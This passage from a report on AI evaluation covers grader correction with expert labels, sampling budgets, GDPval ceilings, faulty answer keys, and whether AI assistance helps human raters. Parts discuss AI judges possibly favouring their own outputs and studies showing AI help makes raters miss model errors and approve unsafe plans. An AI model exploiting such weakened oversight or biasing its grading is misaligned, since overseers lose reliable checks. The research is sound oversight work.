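Here s is the share of good work that the grader passes, and f is the share of bad work that it passes. If s and f are close, small errors in measuring them greatly change the result. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers, with an answer key in place of experts. The method needed fewer labels than a plain random check in only 6 of 56 pairings on a text test, and in none on a test with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using it this way would take four times as many labels as not using it. The tuned version of prediction-powered inference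 largely avoids such losses because λ can fall to nearly zero.

### Which deliverables experts should check

Random checks waste some expert time on deliverables that the grader almost certainly judged correctly. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for sending experts more of the deliverables whose grades are doubtful. The chance that an expert checks a deliverable should be proportional to the square root of the grader's expected squared error on it, up to 100%.

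Suppose the grader is wrong on 4% of routine memos and 36% of complicated ones, and the two kinds are equally common. The square roots are 0.2 and 0.6, so lawyers should check complicated memos three times as often. The correction is then as precise as it would be with random checks, but needs about 20% fewer lawyer verdicts.

The evaluator then has to weight each check by the inverse of its probability. If a memo had a one-in-ten chance of being checked, the difference between the expert's grade and the automatic grader's counts ten times. Without the weights, the complicated memos would dominate the correction. Routine memos also need some chance of being checked, since the grader may be confidently wrong about them.

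In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1, with a typical error of five points, using only about 40% of the usual budget. But the expensive rater in that test was another AI model, and the cheap rater had been trained to imitate it. On a question-answering test with human labels, picking cases the grader was unsure about worked only slightly better than picking at random, because the grader's confidence was a poor predictor of its errors.

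Kim's calculations also suggest modest gains. In one example, the grader predicts expert ratings well on half of the items (ρ² = 0.8) and badly on the rest (ρ² = 0.3). Having experts rate more of the items that the grader predicts badly reduces the expert ratings needed from about 101 to 94.

An evaluator without an automatic grader can group answers by the AI system's stated confidence and check a random sample from each group. Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-5.5's answers with 200 labels. Sampling each group in proportion to its size gave a typical error of 2.5 points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. Taking equal numbers from every group raised the error to 4.6 points, because most answers were in a few large groups.

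As with held-out tasks, the developer must not improve the grader using the cases that experts check. Arawjo warns against even adjusting the grader's prompt after reading the cases where it disagreed with the experts.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Angelopoulos and colleagues also give a formula for how many deliverables to check when the checks are random:

share to check = √( (grader's cost / expert's cost) × D / (Var(E) − D) )

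D is the average squared difference between the expert's and the grader's verdicts. In the memo example, D is 0.15 and Var(E) is 0.2275. If a grader verdict costs $1 and an expert's costs $86, as in GDPval, experts should check about 15% of the memos. If a grader verdict costs ten cents, the share falls to 5%. If D is about as large as Var(E), this version of the method isn't worth using, and experts should judge everything.

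*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) derives a similar square-root rule. In its experiment, the most precise split would have required expensive labels for about 17% of the cases. The researchers bought them for 5%, and still ranked systems with 94% accuracy at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. Under the rule, a larger number of expensive labels is justified when several systems share one correction, since the cost is spread over all the systems. But sharing is risky if the grader favours one system's style, as in the example of Heron and Plover.

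The evaluator also has to choose between adding tasks and adding raters per task. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings were more stable when people rated many documents once each than when they rated half as many documents twice each. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, with a fixed total number of ratings, as many as 100 ratings per item could give more reproducible results. The two studies used different measures of success, and a measure that depends on the spread of people's opinions needs many ratings of the same item. For an average win rate, the earlier advice to add tasks before adding graders still holds.

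Those tasks should go to many different experts. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for habits, such as strictness, that raters carry from one item to the next. On a set of toxicity ratings, this raised the best number of raters per item from 9 to 20 and increased the total budget needed for a significant result.

### When a grader costs more than it saves

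Suppose each new AI system needs a study with 400 independent expert verdicts at $86 each, or $34,400 in all. A developer spends another 1,000 verdicts, worth $86,000, on building a grader. Ignoring the cost of running it, the grader pays for itself after this many studies:

| Correlation ρ | Saving per study | Studies needed to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 (GDPval's grader, roughly) | $3,400 | 26 |
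| 0.7 | $16,900 | 6 |
| 0.9 | $27,900 | 4 |

A company that tests a new version every week could recover the cost quickly with a good grader, though it might need to retrain the grader before completing 26 studies. Someone running a single study should spend the money on expert verdicts.

A prompted grader changes this calculation because it can cost almost nothing to build. Dev and colleagues estimate that grading with GPT-4.1 and a plain rubric cost less than a thousandth as much as using nonexperts. It therefore makes sense to try a prompted grader first, measure ρ in a small pilot, and pay for training only if a higher ρ would save enough to justify it.

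The correction also needs many deliverables that experts haven't judged. An AI system can produce another memo in minutes, but a professional takes hours to prepare a GDPval task, and more outputs on the same tasks don't fully replace new tasks. If the evaluator has only twice as many unjudged tasks as judged ones, a grader with a ρ of 0.7 saves 33% of the labels instead of 49%. Using requests from a firm's ordinary work takes less effort, provided the grader doesn't need a human deliverable for comparison.

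The experts may not be available when the next model comes out. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of AI on executives' decisions, notes that adding newer models becomes infeasible as the organisation loses access to the experts who took part. An automatic grader can still score a new model, but correcting those scores takes new expert verdicts. An evaluator who plans to test later models should keep part of the budget for these verdicts, and have any new experts judge some of the old deliverables to see whether their standards differ from those of the original experts.

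## Can experts still grade work that is better than their own?

Correcting an automatic grader with expert verdicts only helps if the verdicts are right. An expert can judge work without being able to produce it. A junior lawyer who would have misread the liability cap may still follow Memo A's argument and see that it fits the contract. Noticing what a memo leaves out is harder, because the lawyer has to redo part of the work and may overlook the same clause the memo's author did.

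### The rise in GDPval scores

AI work now often matches or beats the professional work in these comparisons. GDPval shows how quickly this happened. The 2026 figures come from Patwardhan and colleagues' conference poster and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026).

| Result | Best model's wins and ties against professionals |
|---|---|
| Original paper, 2025 | 47.6% |
| Conference update, 2026 | about 74% |
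| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 84.9% |

These figures include ties, so the last one means the human deliverable was strictly better in 15.1% of comparisons. Five of the six models in OpenAI's April table scored between 80.3% and 84.9%, so the test was no longer separating them well. *InclusionMed* (2026), a collection of medical tests for AI, drops a test when the three best models all reach 85 out of 100. GDPval was close to that point in April. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's September announcement of GPT-6 Astra gave no GDPval score.

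Grading mistakes also limit how high a model can score. Suppose, as before, that there are no ties and each expert reaches the consensus judgement 82% of the time. A model whose work was truly better on every task would then win only 82% of its comparisons. Experts probably agree more when one deliverable is clearly better, so the real limit should be higher. Still, many of a high-scoring model's losses may be grading errors.

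A comparison with a human deliverable can still show where a model falls short. On GDPval's full design of 1,980 judgements, a model that loses 15% of comparisons has about 300 losses. A second expert could review these losses to separate grading errors from real failures. At 109 minutes each, this would take about 540 hours, compared with 3,600 for the whole study. An evaluator could also make the comparison harder by replacing the human deliverables with work by more senior people or by teams. Models also still do worse than professionals on some kinds of work. On the Remote Labor Index, the best model in November fell short of the professional on most projects.

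### Comparing models with each other

Comparing two models directly avoids the ceiling. Suppose one model beats the human deliverable 85% of the time and another does so 83% of the time. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the first should beat the second in about 54% of direct comparisons:

(0.85/0.15) / (0.85/0.15 + 0.83/0.17) ≈ 0.54

With 1,980 independent judgements per model, the two-point gap in win rates has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so it could easily be chance. Comparing the two models directly would give a clearer answer from half as many judgements. In 1,980 direct comparisons, the first model would be nearly four points above an even split, with a standard error of 1.1 points.

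Comparing two models' work only with each other doesn't show whether either is good enough to use. If developers keep selecting models that win such comparisons, the ratings can keep rising after the work has stopped improving in any way a client would notice. GDPval-AA uses AI judges to make comparisons of this kind. An evaluator can keep some connection to professional standards by including human deliverables in some of the comparisons.

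### Accountants and physicians

In the Mercor study, 12 junior accountants averaged about 37% on simplified tasks. Barton reports that Claude Opus 5 and other recent frontier models scored at or near 100%, and even the best accountant did worse. The accountants' scores on individual tasks ranged from 0% to about 90%, and most attempts took between half an hour and three hours. OpenAI's o3 had passed the accountants' average in spring 2025.

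The task writers had expected a junior accountant to score about 30% and a mid-level one 55%, so the participants did roughly as well as expected. The models' perfect scores also depend on the test having been simplified. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* reports a highest score of 71.5% on the full test. Mercor sells expert data to AI developers, so it benefits if they conclude that they need harder tests written by experts. That is a reason to look for replications, but it doesn't explain the accountants' scores.

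Any of the 12 accountants could have graded Claude's tables using the task authors' answer key. An accountant who didn't have the key would have had to redo the work, and would have been wrong wherever their table differed from Claude's.

OpenAI's *HealthBench Professional* (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) collected conversations in which physicians had asked ChatGPT for help with their work. Three or more physicians wrote and agreed on the rubric for each conversation. Physicians in the matching specialty also wrote their own answers, with unlimited time and access to the web. These answers scored 43.7, compared with 59.0 for GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians and 48.1 for GPT-5.4 without the clinical setup, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

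The cases should have put the models at a disadvantage. Hicks and colleagues included about 3.5 times as many cases that were difficult for recent OpenAI models as a random sample would have, and in about a third of the cases physicians were trying to make the model fail. However, the grading may have helped the models. *InclusionMed* reports that the official judge is GPT-5.4, which is also the model inside the winning system.

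OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports a later comparison judged by physicians. One group of physicians wrote answers with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a separate panel of physicians reviewed these alongside model answers, 3,500 answers in all. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above the physicians' and found that the model missed fewer warning signs. OpenAI was again testing its own product, and the panel may have recognised the AI's style, but the result can't be explained by an AI judge favouring its own answers.

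The physicians' 43.7 is also evidence that experts can judge better than they perform. Several physicians revising a rubric together could say what a good answer needs, although a single specialist answering the same question left much of it out. Their criteria are still hard for newer models. Among the ten leading models in *InclusionMed*, the best met 77.4% of the medical accuracy criteria, weighted by importance, and the median score for gathering missing information was 66.1%.

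### When the answer key is wrong

When an expert and a model disagree about a physics problem with a definite answer, it is possible to check who was right. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in a range of subfields of theoretical physics. A world expert would typically need about a day or less to solve one. GPT-6 Astra, with web search and other tools, got 49 right at an average cost of less than $3.

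Astra's score was lower after the first round of marking, when Chandra and colleagues thought it had failed several more problems. They consulted the experts who had written these problems and found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Astra's answers matched the corrected solutions in every case. The one problem Astra did fail was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and the solution depends partly on a play on the problem's wording.

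A larger audit found the same problem in published tests. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physics faculty and graduate researchers reviewed six benchmarks. On the three drawn from public exercises and exams, only 4 of the 152 failures they reviewed were the model's errors. The others came from wrong reference solutions, unclear questions or faulty grading. One grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent √6P/18.

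| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol before the audit | After |
|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 32.3% | 87.5% |

These gains are not all due to corrected marks, because the auditors also removed questions. HLE-Physics shrank from 202 questions to 116.

### What wrong labels do to a grader

An expert's mistakes do more damage when the AI is good. Suppose experts write an answer key for 1,000 questions and get 6% of the answers wrong, and the AI's answer never matches a wrong key.

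| | AI is right on 50% | AI is right on 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers marked wrong | 30 | 57 |
| Wrong answers marked wrong | 500 | 50 |
| Share of "wrong" labels that are mistaken | 6% | 53% |

The experts are equally careful in both cases. But with the stronger AI, more than half of the work labelled bad in the grader's training data would actually be good.

Such errors average out if they are random, as in Goldberg's formulas, but not if they follow a pattern. If many lawyers still apply a rule on liability caps that a recent judgment overturned, the grader will learn to fail memos that apply the new rule. A developer who then uses the grader as a reward model will train the AI to repeat the lawyers' mistake.

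Testing the grader on the same kind of labels hides the problem. With the stronger AI, a perfect grader would agree with the experts on only 94.3% of answers, because it would pass the 57 that they had wrongly failed. A grader that had learned the experts' mistakes could score higher, in which case the developer would choose the worse grader with no reason to suspect that it was worse.

Physicists could find the errors by working through the problem again, but when experts compare two memos, nobody may ever discover that the losing memo was right. It is therefore worth asking the experts to look again whenever a strong model confidently disagrees with them. The evaluator also has to recheck a random sample of the labels on which the model and the experts agree. Ansari and colleagues audited four of their six benchmarks only on questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Such a check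 can't find errors that the model and the answer key share, so it tends to make the model look better.

### Smaller questions, better-matched raters and more time

An expert who can't judge a whole deliverable may still be able to check parts of it. Chandra and colleagues turned formulas into numbers so that a marker could compare two results without being able to derive either. A lawyer can check whether a contract contains the exception that a memo relies on, whether each cited case exists, and whether the memo includes every deadline in the contract. But these small checks don't establish whether the advice is wise. In the study by Bologna and colleagues, physicians agreed more about correctness when judging single sentences than when judging whole answers, but much less about relevance.

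More senior raters can help, but expertise in the specific subject may matter more than rank. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of their 50 problems. Ansari and colleagues accordingly assigned each problem to someone from its subfield. A lawyer with six years in supply contracts may rate a contract memo better than a senior partner who handles mergers. GDPval's requirement of four years in an occupation doesn't guarantee such specific expertise.

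Extra time doesn't always help. The physicians still did worse than OpenAI's model with unlimited time, but the physicists found their own errors once a conflicting answer showed them where to look. Any extra time is probably best spent on the points where two experts, or an expert and a model, disagree.

### Does AI help make raters more accurate?

AI can also help raters find errors by listing a memo's weaknesses or picking out the clauses relevant to each claim. The largest experiments on this kind of help used crowd workers instead of professionals and produced conflicting results.

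*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, compared an AI fact-checker with human raters at marking 1,918 AI-written sentences as accurate or inaccurate. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of unassisted raters was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the raters were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the raters' verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

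The researchers then tried ten forms of help. Showing raters only the search results and quotations that the AI had found raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%, which implies about 85% on the 280 difficult sentences. Raters relied too much on the help when it included the AI's verdict, confidence and explanation. As raters gained practice, showing only evidence stopped helping, and the more leading forms of help made their ratings worse.

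*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found that AI help can make raters worse at the part of the job they are needed for. The study's 416 raters made 35,613 judgements on questions about facts, bias, deception and unsafe plans. In one condition, Claude Sonnet gave raters three possible answers with reasons. In another, Gemini split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. The figures below are for the most common answer among three raters.

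| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| All questions, help from Sonnet | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Questions Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| All questions, help from Gemini | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Questions Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed because raters did better on questions the model got right. But they corrected far fewer of the model's errors, and an evaluator who already has the model's answers needs people mainly for those corrections. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and one of its other suggestions was right, raters seldom chose the right one, even though they couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred.

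This problem gets easier to miss as AI improves. Suppose an assistant is right 95% of the time and raters respond to it as they did to Sonnet. At the study's rates, help would raise their overall accuracy from about 74% to 80%, but the share of all questions on which they corrected the assistant would fall from 1.8% to 1.0%. An evaluator who looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that the help was working, although the assistant alone would score 95%.

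Shi and colleagues compared the conditions but did not establish that the help caused the differences. The assistants had no web search, while the benchmark models had it for some factual questions. That may explain part of the decline, but raters with help also approved more unsafe plans, and judging those plans didn't depend on web search.

Help can also make raters agree without making them more accurate. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One paper is far too little to measure the effect, and nobody knows the right score. But four ratings based on one critique aren't independent, so their close agreement is a poor reason for confidence, even though the panel would look reliable under the Spearman–Brown formula.

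Earlier results on AI critics were also mixed. Jain and colleagues describe CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that found faults in AI output better than individual people did, but people working with it did no better than the model alone.

Professionals may be better than crowd workers at rejecting a bad critique, but they may also be too busy to check it. The design of *EduPanel* (2026) can test this. Twelve experts in Taiwan rated teaching videos without help, then revised their ratings after seeing an AI's scores. Some of those scores contained planted errors of at least two points. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had changed its scores. Researchers can count how often the experts reject planted errors and how often they reject sound scores. The reference scores may be biased because the researcher who settled them had read the AI's comments, so *EduPanel* also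 uses an average of the experts' first ratings.

An evaluator can use the same order for contract memos. Lawyers would record a verdict without help, see the clauses relevant to each disputed point, and then decide whether to change their verdict. Hiding the AI's own verdict gives them less reason to defer to it. The evaluator should keep both sets of verdicts, because only the first can be used to test an automatic grader independently of the AI that helped the lawyers.
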